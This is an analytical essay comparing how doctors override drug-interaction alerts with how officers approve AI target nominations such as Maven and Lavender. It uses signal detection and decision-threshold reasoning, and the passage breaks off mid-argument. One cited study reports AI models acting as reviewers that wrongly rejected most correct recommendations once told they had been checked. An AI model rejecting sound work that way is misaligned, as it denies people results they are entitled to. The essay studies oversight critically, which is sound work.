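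In *Expedient or Reckless?*, war crimes researcher Elliott tries to reconcile the accounts. Elliott notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second review, and suggests that the military was describing how the process should work while the sources described what analysts did in the rush after 7 October. Elliott's main support for this is the speed of the bombing. The Israeli air force announced that it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty to review targets at a time, and finds it implausible that they could have reviewed that many diligently.

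The pace of bombing is a reason to worry about the quality of review, but it doesn't corroborate the figure of 20 seconds per target. Ten lawyers sharing 36 targets an hour would have nearly 17 minutes for each one, about 50 times as long. That may still be far too little time to decide whether to bomb someone's home, and any targets the lawyers rejected would also have taken up time. The number of lawyers is a guess, however, and some of the targets were probably known Hamas sites that needed less work.

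Cox, a former military lawyer who replied beneath Elliott's essay, objected to building the case on unnamed sources and pointed out that lawyers don't have to review every target. In thousands of reviews of target files, Cox had "very often" identified concerns that a non-specialist would have missed, and on several occasions had averted a strike that would have killed or injured civilians. This testimony is just as hard to verify. It also comes from a much slower war in Afghanistan, and Cox did not say that a machine had nominated any of the targets. Still, it is a first-hand account of a reviewer regularly finding problems.

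In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) wrote that the early reports of review in seconds were probably wrong. They cite a 2024 Washington Post article and say that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. They make this claim in a footnote to an experiment with West Point cadets and treat the controversy as beyond their paper's scope. The footnote somewhat lowers the credibility of the 20-second figure, but it can't settle the matter.

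The two explanations can also overlap. If commanders decide that a certain score is high enough for an attack, an analyst who quickly approves everyone above it is carrying out policy. The analyst would have few grounds for rejecting anyone, and the commanders would have accepted the error rate in advance. Calling the problem automation bias would then wrongly blame the analyst for the commanders' decision.

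### What officials and critics say about Maven in the Iran war

American officials insist that people make the decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions," ABC 17 News reported. That may well be true, but it doesn't show how often people reject the machine's nominations, since it would be true even if they had approved every one they saw.

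Without a rejection rate, critics point to the scale of the campaign. According to the legal commentary site Just Security, the more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours were ten times the number the United States could process before Maven. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people can work in parallel. A cell of 20, the size the Army tested in its exercises, would have nearly half an hour of one person's time per target if everyone worked around the clock. Nobody has published how many people checked the Iranian targets, or how many of those targets the military had prepared before the war.

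The number of targets struck also doesn't equal the number of nominations that people reviewed. Air Force Times, citing the Washington Post, reported that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in those 24 hours, which suggests that some of the thousand or more targets came from elsewhere. It also reported that Maven used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets by importance and to draft a legal justification for each strike. The drafted justifications may be a bigger worry than speed, because a reviewer who receives a nomination with its legal case already written has to look elsewhere for reasons to reject it. When members of Congress asked whether a human had verified one target, a school in Minab, they received no official explanation at first.

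On 16 September, members of the House of Representatives held a hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None of them appeared as an operator or commander of Maven, so their warning, though reasonable and probably well informed, is not first-hand evidence of how its users behave.

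### Civilian deaths after Maven reached Somalia

If people were approving bad nominations, civilian harm might rise where the military used the machine. In *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars study, Shabibi (2026) examined Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's computer vision in December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes there since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven with the two years after. The table uses figures from a summary of the study, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Deaths per strike are calculated from the first two rows.

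| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes, though deaths per strike also rose by about a third. Maven may have contributed to both increases, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. But shortly before, the Trump administration had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", relaxed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. These changes could have produced the same figures without any AI. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven, so Shabibi could not compare those strikes with the rest.

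The study therefore can't show that Maven caused the deaths, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. Its more modest conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is better supported. Palantir responded that the technology is critical to protecting civilians, but Bot Mutiny's summary includes no figures from the company to support this.

The low accuracy of the first models counts against near-universal approval. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Shabibi draws on, puts their detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. These figures are not specific to Somalia, and "accuracy" can mean several things. But if most detections were wrong, analysts must have dismissed or ignored many of them, because the military could hardly have acted on them all.

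Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Maven's detection of the vehicle was correct, but it didn't settle whether the people inside were legitimate targets. An analyst who checked only the label would have had no reason to reject it.

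### Why few rejections need not mean poor review

If the Pentagon did publish a figure, and it showed that officers reject 2% of the nominations they receive, the officers could be rubber-stamping, or earlier reviewers could have already removed most of the bad nominations. Suppose the software marks 1,000 objects. Analysts discard 600 because the label is wrong, and planners drop another 300 because the target is unimportant or too close to civilians. An officer then receives the remaining 100 and rejects two. The officer's rejection rate is 2%, even though people have rejected 902 of the original 1,000 objects.

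If the Israeli process works as Mimran and Dahan describe it, the final decision-maker would see a similarly filtered list. Usually, no colleague removes pointless drug warnings before a doctor sees them. Comparing doctors' overrides with officers' rejections can therefore mean comparing the first human check in one process with the last in another.

A low rejection rate is also to be expected if most nominations are correct. Nine of Patriot's 11 engagements in Iraq were against real missiles, and refusing any of those nine would have endangered the people the crew was protecting. In a war with no false tracks, a perfect crew would never reject anything, so its record would be the same as that of a crew that approved everything without checking.

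Some refusals may not appear in the count because no one clicks "reject". An analyst with doubts can ask for another drone pass and let the nomination lapse, and a battery commander can leave the launchers on standby. Either choice can prevent a wrongful strike.

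## What override rate would a good reviewer have?

A good reviewer's override rate depends on how often the machine is wrong. If 92% of a hospital's drug alerts are false, a perfect doctor overrides 92% of them, and if 10% of a targeting system's nominations are wrong, a perfect officer rejects 10%. So flawless clinicians and flawless weapon supervisors could have very different override rates. An override rate that matches the machine's error rate doesn't prove good review, because a person can override the right number of outputs and still pick the wrong ones.

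Two invented examples, one about drugs and one about weapons, illustrate this. Their numbers don't describe any real hospital or army.

### A thousand drug orders

Suppose doctors place 1,000 orders and 10 of them are dangerous, which is a base rate of 1%. The software flags 9 of the 10 dangerous orders, which is a hit rate of 90%. It also flags 99 of the 990 safe orders, which is a false alarm rate of 10%.

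That sounds like a decent system, but the doctors see 108 alerts and only nine are right. The share of alerts that are right is the positive predictive value, here 9/108, or 8.3%. A perfect reviewer would heed those nine alerts and override the other 99, for an override rate of 91.7%. In general:

ideal override rate = 1 − positive predictive value

(The tenth dangerous order never triggers an alert, so even a perfect reviewer of alerts can't stop it.)

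A doctor who overrides 97 of the 108 alerts, or 89.8%, has a nearly perfect override rate, but the rate doesn't show which alerts the doctor heeded. If the 11 heeded alerts include all nine correct ones, the doctor stops every dangerous order that the software flagged, along with two safe ones. If the doctor picks the 11 at random, they will on average include only about one of the nine, and the other eight dangerous orders will go through.

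Real data can leave the same uncertainty. At Leuven, where doctors overrode 88.2% of very severe alerts, Van De Sijpe and colleagues found that pharmacists thought they needed to step in after 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. If that share holds for all the overrides, doctors wrongly overrode about three of every 100 alerts and accepted about 12. The pharmacists didn't review the accepted alerts, so the actual override rate is consistent with both good and poor review. If all 12 acceptances were right, the doctors heeded about four-fifths of the alerts that mattered, and the ideal override rate was about 85%. If none were right, the doctors missed every alert that mattered, and the ideal rate was about 97%.

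### Rare dangers and false alarms

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* points out that crashes are so uncommon that only a small proportion of a collision warning's alarms will precede one, even if the warning has a high hit rate and few false alarms per mile.

The base rate can greatly change the ideal override rate even when the machine stays the same. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 people search sonar images for naval mines. Software drew a rectangle around anything it classed as a mine. Half the images contained a mine, and the researchers ran the software at two settings, each correct on 83% of images. The strict setting found 39 of 50 mines and gave six false alarms on 50 empty images. The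 loose setting found 45 mines and gave 12 false alarms. The share of rectangles that marked real mines (the positive predictive value) was therefore 87% at the strict setting and 79% at the loose one, so a perfect reviewer would have overridden 13% and 21% of the rectangles, respectively.

Most seabed has far fewer mines than that. If only one image in 100 contained a mine, the cautious setting's positive predictive value would fall to about 6%, and a perfect reviewer would override 94% of its rectangles.

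Knocton and colleagues say that navies usually prefer eager settings because missing a mine can have such serious consequences. They also note that the parameters of operational systems can't be made public, so outsiders couldn't work out the ideal rejection rate even if an armed force published its actual one.

### A hundred target nominations

Suppose a targeting system makes 100 nominations and 10 are wrong. The positive predictive value is 90%, so a perfect reviewer rejects 10%.

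A less capable reviewer catches half the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound nominations. That makes five correct rejections and, on average, 4.5 mistaken ones, for a rejection rate of 9.5%. An inspector who looked only at this rate would be satisfied, even though five wrong nominations have gone through. A reviewer who rejected 10 nominations at random would match the ideal rate exactly but let about nine errors through, about one fewer than a reviewer who rejected nothing.

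If a machine makes errors, a reviewer who rejects nothing has caught none of them, so a rejection rate of zero is more informative than most other rates.

People sometimes match their responses to a machine's accuracy. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of them responded to roughly the share of alarms they could expect to be true. Their override rates would have looked close to ideal, but matching the rate doesn't require being able to tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of alarms are true and someone responds to a quarter of the alarms at random, they miss three-quarters of the true ones. They make the right choice 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% if they ignored every alarm.

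### Discrimination and leaning

An override rate reflects both discrimination, which is the reviewer's ability to tell the machine's correct outputs from its wrong ones, and the reviewer's general leaning towards yes or no. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who supervise AI.

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate the difference with breast cancer screening. Suppose a radiologist orders more tests whenever the chance of cancer is at least 5%. This might catch 80 of 100 cancers and send 20 of 100 healthy women for unnecessary tests. Lowering the threshold to 2% might catch 95 of the cancers but send 50 of the healthy women for tests. The radiologist would catch more cancers without being any better at reading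 the images.

The usual measure of discrimination is d′ ("d-prime"), and the usual measure of leaning is c. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies both to people checking AI-assisted work. For a reviewer of nominations, they are:

d′ = z(share of wrong nominations rejected) − z(share of sound nominations rejected)

c = −½ × [z(share of wrong nominations rejected) + z(share of sound nominations rejected)]

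The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.64. The reviewer who rejects half of the wrong nominations and 5% of the sound ones therefore has a d′ of 1.64. Someone who rejects at random has a d′ of 0. A higher c means the reviewer leans more towards approval.

The table compares this reviewer with two others who have the same d′ but different leanings. All three review the same 100 nominations, and the counts are averages.

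| Reviewer | c | Wrong nominations rejected, of 10 | Sound nominations rejected, of 90 | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More trusting | 1.50 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 3.4% |
| Original | 0.82 | 5 | 4.5 | 9.5% |
| More suspicious | 0.02 | 7.9 | 18 | 25.9% |

An army could move its officers from the first row to the last just by telling them to be more suspicious. The officers would catch about five more errors and reject about 17 more sound nominations, without getting any better at distinguishing the two.

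In an experiment reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), students steered a moving target with a joystick while an alarm helped them watch a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In one version, the alarm went off 72 times, and 40 of those alarms were true. The students agreed with 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones. Overall, they overrode about a third of the alarms, while a perfect reviewer would have overridden the 44% that were false. The students were clearly telling true alarms from false ones, since they overrode false alarms about nine times as often, but their overall override rate only suggests that they were somewhat too trusting.

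A reviewer can also become far too ready to reject correct work while still catching errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models review restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. The evidence exposing the error was always visible, and the models together caught at least 99% of the errors. The researchers then attached increasingly detailed accounts of the checking each recommendation had supposedly received. The share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. A reviewer that rejects nearly everything will catch nearly every error by default, but the models named the actual fault in 98% of their catches, so they could still recognise errors.

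Discrimination also depends on what the reviewer can see. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists access to relevant information as a precondition for successful monitoring. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no such information, so their d′ in that minute would have been close to zero however hard they concentrated.

### When a doubtful warning is worth heeding

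A perfect reviewer knows which warnings are right, but a real one has only a probability and must weigh the costs of both mistakes. Let p be the probability that a warning is right, H the harm that heeding a correct warning prevents, and D the cost of stopping a sound action. Heeding the warning brings an expected benefit of p × H and an expected cost of (1 − p) × D. It is worth heeding when

p × H > (1 − p) × D, which rearranges to p > D/(D + H).

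Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, derive the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. The rule can also be used to infer someone's values from their choices. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

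In the drug example, heeding all 108 alerts prevents nine harms and stops 99 safe orders. That is worthwhile only if 9H is greater than 99D, so one harm (H) has to be more than 11 times as bad as stopping one safe order (D). A fatal bleed could easily be that much worse than a minute spent choosing another antibiotic, but a mild stomach upset probably isn't that much worse than going without the best available drug.

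The best override rate for a doctor who can't tell the alerts apart is either 0% or 100%. To this doctor, every alert has an 8.3% chance of being right. If H is 20 times D, the threshold is 4.8%, so the doctor should heed them all. If H is only five times D, the threshold is 16.7%, so the doctor should override them all. One of those rates is always at least as good as overriding a random 92% of alerts.

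A doctor who can partly distinguish correct alerts from false ones can do better. Suppose 18 of the alerts concern patients with failing kidneys, and eight of the nine correct alerts are among them. An alert in this group has a 44% chance of being right, compared with about 1% for the other 90. If H is again 20 times D, the doctor should heed the 18 and override the rest. This stops eight dangerous orders and 10 safe ones, for a net benefit of 150D, compared with 81D for heeding every alert. The override rate is 83%, which is below the perfect reviewer's 91.7% but is the best rate for someone with this much information.

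Putting numbers on D and H is the hard part. Rousson and Zumbrunn accept that the ratio is subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients. Users may also need better information about p. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, people chose the threshold at which a system would indicate a fault. No group chose the best threshold, but people who knew the system's predictive values came closest. This suggests a doctor would find "one in 12 of these alerts is right" more helpful than "this software catches 90% of dangerous orders".

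*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) also warns against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the harm. If "dangerous" means the order will certainly injure the patient, H is the full injury. If it means the order breaks a safety rule, and only one such order in 10 injures anyone, H is a tenth of an injury. Heeding every alert would then make sense only if the injury were more than 110 times as bad as stopping a safe order.

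### What counts as correct

The weapon example counts a nomination as sound if the machine has identified the target correctly. But striking a correctly identified target may still be unlawful, for instance if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose this applies to 15 of the 90 correctly identified targets. A perfect reviewer would then reject 25 nominations instead of 10. An officer who checked only identity, without error, would approve 15 unlawful strikes while rejecting 10 nominations, the number that seems right given the machine's accuracy.

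The right override rate for drug alerts also depends on what counts as a correct alert. If an alert counts as correct whenever the two drugs can interact, a well-kept database could have a positive predictive value near 100%, and doctors should hardly ever override its alerts. The Leuven figures imply a positive predictive value between 3% and 15% if an alert counts as correct only when the patient's treatment needs to change.

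## Does it matter whether the machine objects to a plan or proposes one?

A drug alert appears after a doctor has chosen a drug, whereas a target nomination usually arrives before an officer has chosen a target. Engineers call software that comments on a user's own solution a critiquing system. Defence Research and Development Canada's 2003 introduction to critiquing systems describes them as suitable where users want to keep control of the decision, and adds that they can work with limited knowledge. Drug-interaction software fits this description because it stores facts about pairs of drugs and takes little account of the patient.

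Whether the machine objects to a plan or proposes one could explain much of the contrast between the two fields. In both jobs, one response lets the action go ahead and leaves the reviewer with nothing more to do. A doctor who clicks "Override" has finished with that order, while one who cancels the order has to find another drug. An officer who approves a nomination can move on to the next, while one who rejects it may have to justify the decision. The same habit could therefore appear as overrides in hospital records and as approvals in military ones.

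This is an inference from how the two jobs work, and neither the override studies nor the weapon inquiries tested it. The "easy" response here means the one that completes the task, which for a Patriot crew is the same as doing nothing only in automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode the crew has to act in order to fire, so doing nothing would prevent the launch.

Doctors might instead override alerts out of attachment to their own plans. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Some described clicking through alerts automatically when a colleague had told them what to order. The plan wasn't theirs, so attachment can't be the only reason for overrides. Cancelling a senior doctor's order is also more trouble than cancelling one's own.

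### Judging before or after seeing the advice

If people tend to let an existing plan go ahead, a machine's advice should sway them more when they see it before forming a view. Several experiments have varied whether people saw the advice before or after making their own judgment. In others, including Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's study of West Point cadets, everyone judged first.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists, who each searched 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. AI software put a red triangle beside any finding with a confidence score of at least 60%, and about half of these flags were right. Eleven radiologists saw the flags from the start. The other eight saw them only after recording their own diagnoses, which they could then revise.

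Radiologists who saw the flags immediately reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgment first. The flag itself seems to have had an effect beyond that of the confidence score, which everyone could eventually see. Radiologists who saw the flags immediately reported 48% of the findings just above the cut-off and 20% of those just below it. Among those who judged first, the figures were 40% and 25%. The order mattered, but the six-percentage-point difference is far smaller than the apparent gap between clinicians and weapon supervisors.

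The eight who judged first revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, or 5% of those that conflicted with the software.

How often these eight radiologists overrode the software depends on which flags are counted. The software flagged roughly 1,160 findings, and the radiologists rejected 35% of them. But they had already found most of the others unaided. Only about 450 flags contradicted a radiologist's first diagnosis, and the radiologist accepted 47 of those. Counting only the flags that contradicted them, the radiologists overrode about 90%.

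A hospital's override rate resembles the 90% figure because an alert appears only after the doctor has ordered the drug. The machine's nominations include targets the officer would have picked anyway, so an officer's rejection rate would resemble the 35% figure. Two equally stubborn reviewers could therefore produce very different rates. Even so, rejecting 35% is far from approving almost everything, so the method of counting can't account for the whole difference.

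People are sometimes more willing to change their minds. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. Some doctors saw the AI's diagnoses first. The rest worked alone, then received the AI's diagnoses and its critique of theirs, and had to keep or revise their answers.

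Doctors working alone scored 75%, which rose to 82% after the AI's second opinion. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85%, but chance could explain the gap between 82% and 85%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the second opinion improved the score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. Fourteen doctors in the second-opinion group never typed a question to the AI, but all still changed something.

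This result counts against the idea that people simply stick with their plans. The doctors may have been readier to reconsider because they were volunteers with no patients waiting, but the quality of the objection probably mattered more. The AI scored close to 90% on its own and gave reasons for its disagreements, while a pop-up that names two categories of drug gives none.

Letting the doctor go first also made the AI's supposedly independent list less independent. In a sample of cases, the list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time if the AI had received them beforehand, and 3% if it had not. An AI that reads a plan before critiquing it may end up endorsing it, a problem that a lookup table of drug pairs doesn't have.

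### When the machine's answer is the easy one

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness statements. A supposed AI rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

In that third case, 66% of the people who judged first got the answer right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's wrong rating. The people who had judged first then saw the rating too, and had to confirm or modify it. Only 43% of them gave the right answer at this step, close to the 34% in the other group, so judging first had lost most of its benefit. A second experiment, with 260 people and more obvious cases, had the same outcome.

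However, only 25 of the 150 ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong rating, even though confirming it took one click and changing it meant choosing from a list. Another 67 chose "medium", which was neither the AI's answer nor the right one. The bad advice mostly made people unsure, which one would not expect if they were just trying to finish the task.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the order of judgement from the effect of the default. Even the people who had already judged had to confirm or modify the machine's answer, whereas a doctor who gets a drug alert can keep their own prescription with one click. A version with a "keep my answer" button would test the default-action explanation much better.

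Agudo and colleagues modelled their screen on RisCanvi, software that officials in Catalonia use to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The 3.2% appears to cover every rating, including the low ones, so it may not show how often officials disagree with high-risk ratings. But an official who changes a rating needs a second person to validate the change, and this extra work may help explain why officials rarely disagree.

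A study of airline pilots offers a closer parallel to targeting, because a computer proposed plans to professionals. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues gave 30 pilots one of three tools for changing a route in flight. The tools differed in how much the computer helped and when. With one tool, four times as many pilots accepted a poor plan.

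*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, which also tested 27 flight dispatchers, found that an early recommendation influenced how people assessed the situation as well as how they compared the alternatives. This is more worrying than laziness, because a person whose view of the situation already comes from the machine can check its plan in good faith and still find nothing wrong.

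### Could false alarms explain the pattern alone?

A sceptic could say that doctors' behaviour doesn't need this explanation. If most drug alerts are wrong and most nominations are right, good reviewers would override most alerts and approve most nominations without sharing any habit.

Separating the explanations requires alerts that are usually right or nominations that are often wrong. The best clinical test is the group of former hard stops in Edrees and colleagues' study, where reviewers found almost no override appropriate. False alarms within that group can't explain why clinicians overrode the alerts so often, though clinicians may have stopped reading alerts because of false alarms elsewhere.

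The weapon cases include a counterexample to the default-action explanation. Analysts must have disregarded many of the early Maven models' detections, so people evidently don't accept every proposal when most are plainly bad.

False alarms probably account for most of the clinical override rate. The ease of overriding an alert may help explain why the rate falls so little when the danger is greater. In Edrees and colleagues' study, clinicians overrode 87% of the former hard stops and 96% of the other high-priority alerts.

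### What the reviewer knows and what a check costs

A doctor often knows why a warning doesn't apply, as Leuven's doctors did when they had already checked a patient's heart trace. An operator may have only the system's own display to go on, as was nearly the case for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

The value of a check depends on what it can reveal as well as how long it takes. Suppose a reviewer is about to give the easy response. Let p be the probability that this would be a mistake, H the harm the mistake would cause, r the chance that a check would expose it, and C the cost of checking. If the check never leads the reviewer to stop a sound action, it is better than giving the easy response unchecked when

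r × p × H > C

In the invented hospital, one alert in 12 is right. Suppose overriding a correct alert does as much harm as losing 100 minutes of a doctor's time. A check that would expose nine in ten of these mistakes is then worth up to 7.5 minutes per alert. For the 90 alerts about patients with healthy kidneys, only one of which is right, the same check is worth just one minute. A two-minute search of the records is therefore worthwhile for an average alert but not for these. A doctor who already knows the answer doesn't need to search, so even a very fast override can be informed.

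For a nomination, H may be somebody's death, so even a weak check can justify a lot of an analyst's time, though no amount of time helps if r is zero. If the radar shows a missile heading for an air defence crew, C includes the chance that they die while checking, so acting early is more reasonable for them than for an analyst choosing which building to bomb next week.

When the queue is long, time spent checking one item leaves less for the rest. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which people had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers. That is about 15 seconds per answer, less than the 20 seconds reported for Lavender. Many participants tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses, which is a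 sensible use of limited time if somebody knows what those weaknesses are.

Time pressure can also make experts give more weight to advice. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) moved, on average, about halfway from their own first estimate towards the AI's, and the AI influenced them more when they had to hurry. People may check less just because an answer is available. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites earlier work in which people with access to AI checked facts less when answering medical questions, and shoppers using an AI search tool tended to accept its first answer.

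Doctors' independent knowledge of their patients still doesn't fully explain why they override alerts. If it were the main reason, emergency doctors should override fewer alerts than doctors on general wards, who usually have longer to get to know their patients. In a study from Poly and colleagues' review, emergency doctors overrode far more. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't refute it, because emergency doctors are busier and may see different alerts.

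People who have the facts don't always use them, either. In Agudo and colleagues' second experiment, all the witness statements in a case pointed clearly to the same verdict, but only about 30% of people judged all three wrongly rated cases correctly when they could see the AI's rating. One junior doctor interviewed by Newton and colleagues admitted remembering that an alert was irrelevant but not which drugs it mentioned. The doctor may have been right about the alert but wasn't using what they knew about the patient.

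### Who answers for a mistake, and how soon it shows

Checking takes effort from the reviewer, but someone else usually suffers the harm if the reviewer skips it. Blame can make the reviewer care about that harm. A junior doctor told Newton and colleagues that alerts about discharge medicines were welcome because a mistake "is on you legally". Another said that if a message went to the whole team, it was "everyone's job", and doctors gave such alerts lower priority.

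Money can have a similar effect. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgement on about 35% of questions without AI advice and about 1% with it. When money was at stake, the figure with advice rose to 7%. Across the later experiments, payment also made people more likely to override the advice, which improved their accuracy.

This matters for interpreting most of the laboratory evidence. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that people matched faces much less accurately after seeing wrong predictions, but it warns that mistakes in its experiments had no consequences. Participants may have accepted advice that they would have questioned at work.

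Fear of blame doesn't neatly explain the opposite override rates, though. An override leaves a record that the doctor saw the warning, which could count against the doctor in court if the patient then bleeds. Fear of blame should therefore make doctors heed more alerts than they do. They may think a lawsuit is very unlikely, or expect to defend the decision on the grounds that other doctors override these alerts too.

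An officer can be protected in a different way, by having followed procedure. US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had done so in the Tornado shootdown. A crew that disbelieved the same display and let a real missile through would have found its decision much harder to defend. But relying on the machine doesn't always protect an officer, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the director involved in the later shootdown. Agudo and colleagues observe that people tend to credit the algorithm when a system works and blame the human supervisor when it fails.

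*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a legal study covering both medicine and weapons, argues that lawmakers often add a person to a system without working out what that person is meant to do. It lists correcting errors and being accountable as separate possible roles. Someone can be fully accountable for a strike but have no way to discover that it is wrong, and then the threat of punishment won't improve their review.

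The European Union's AI Act, which doesn't apply to military systems, divides these duties between suppliers and their customers. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the supplier of a high-risk system must enable the people overseeing it to remain aware of automation bias, and the customer must assign competent people to that role. They object that this bias also has motivational and organisational causes, which a supplier can't control. It would also be hard to prove in a given case, because the right decision may be unknown.

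Feedback has the same problem. A doctor who cancels a useful drug immediately faces extra work or an annoyed colleague. A wrong override may cause bleeding days later, on another doctor's shift, and the patient's illness may look like the cause. Even an inappropriate override usually causes no harm, so a doctor's own experience makes overriding seem safe.

In air defence, a crew that wrongly refuses to fire may find out within a minute. A wrong strike on the ground can take far longer to discover. The video shows that the missile hit the vehicle, but it may not show who was inside, and the military may dispute the survivors' account, as it did after the strike that injured Barakat in Syria. In both fields, then, people often learn the consequences of stopping an action quickly but take longer to discover the harm from letting one proceed.

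Faster feedback might not solve this. The Army quickly learned of its mistake with the Tornado and added a safeguard, which then failed. Some of the doctors in Newton and colleagues' study started paying attention again after making an error, but one described becoming complacent again once nothing had gone wrong for a long time.

### Liability and the length of the warning list

The risk of lawsuits also gives the companies that write the warnings a reason to include drug pairs that almost never cause harm. If a company leaves a pair out of its database and a patient dies after taking both drugs, the missing entry is easy to point to in court. If it includes a pair that is almost always safe, thousands of doctors lose a few seconds each, but none of them has a claim worth bringing. A hospital has a similar reason to leave the warning on, since it would have to defend switching it off if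 a patient were hurt.

This reasoning helps explain why so many alerts are false, but it is an argument from incentives, not one based on a count of lawsuits. Limited software can also cause false alerts. Leuven's needless warnings about blood thinners came from a crude time window, which has no obvious connection to fear of lawsuits.

Liability also can't completely prevent shorter lists, because the practices that Slight and colleagues studied pruned their database, and other hospitals can switch off whole grades of interaction. Crootof and colleagues find that liability rules can encourage institutions to keep a person in a decision or discourage them from doing so. A drug-alert supplier has a clear reason to keep the doctor in charge, because it can then include every doubtful warning and leave the doctor to decide which ones to ignore.

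## How do a machine's errors teach people to ignore it or trust it?

A doctor whose software includes every doubtful warning sees many false alarms and learns from them. What people learn from a machine's errors depends partly on whether the errors are false alarms or misses, in which the machine fails to warn of a real problem.

Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, distinguished two ways of depending on a warning system. Compliance is acting when the system signals, and reliance is not acting when it is silent. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, gives the example of a smoke detector. People comply with it by leaving the building when it sounds and rely on it by staying when it doesn't.

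A doctor complies with drug-interaction software by heeding an alert, and relies on it by assuming that an order without an alert is safe. An analyst complies with a targeting system by accepting its nomination, and relies on it by not searching the rest of the video. Override rates measure only compliance, so a doctor who dismisses every alert may still rely heavily on the software when none appears.

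The students in Meyer's experiment judged visual signals in a simulated production plant, with help from a warning indicator whose validity varied. They partly adjusted to its quality but kept responding to worthless warnings throughout. The worthless warnings were hardest to ignore when the display combined them with the information the students were judging. Maven's yellow boxes, drawn on the video itself, seem to be this kind of display, though Meyer tested only simpler ones.

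### What false alarms and misses do

Frequent false alarms should reduce compliance, so people become slower to act on an alarm. Frequent misses should reduce reliance, so people stop assuming that no alarm means no problem and keep looking for themselves.

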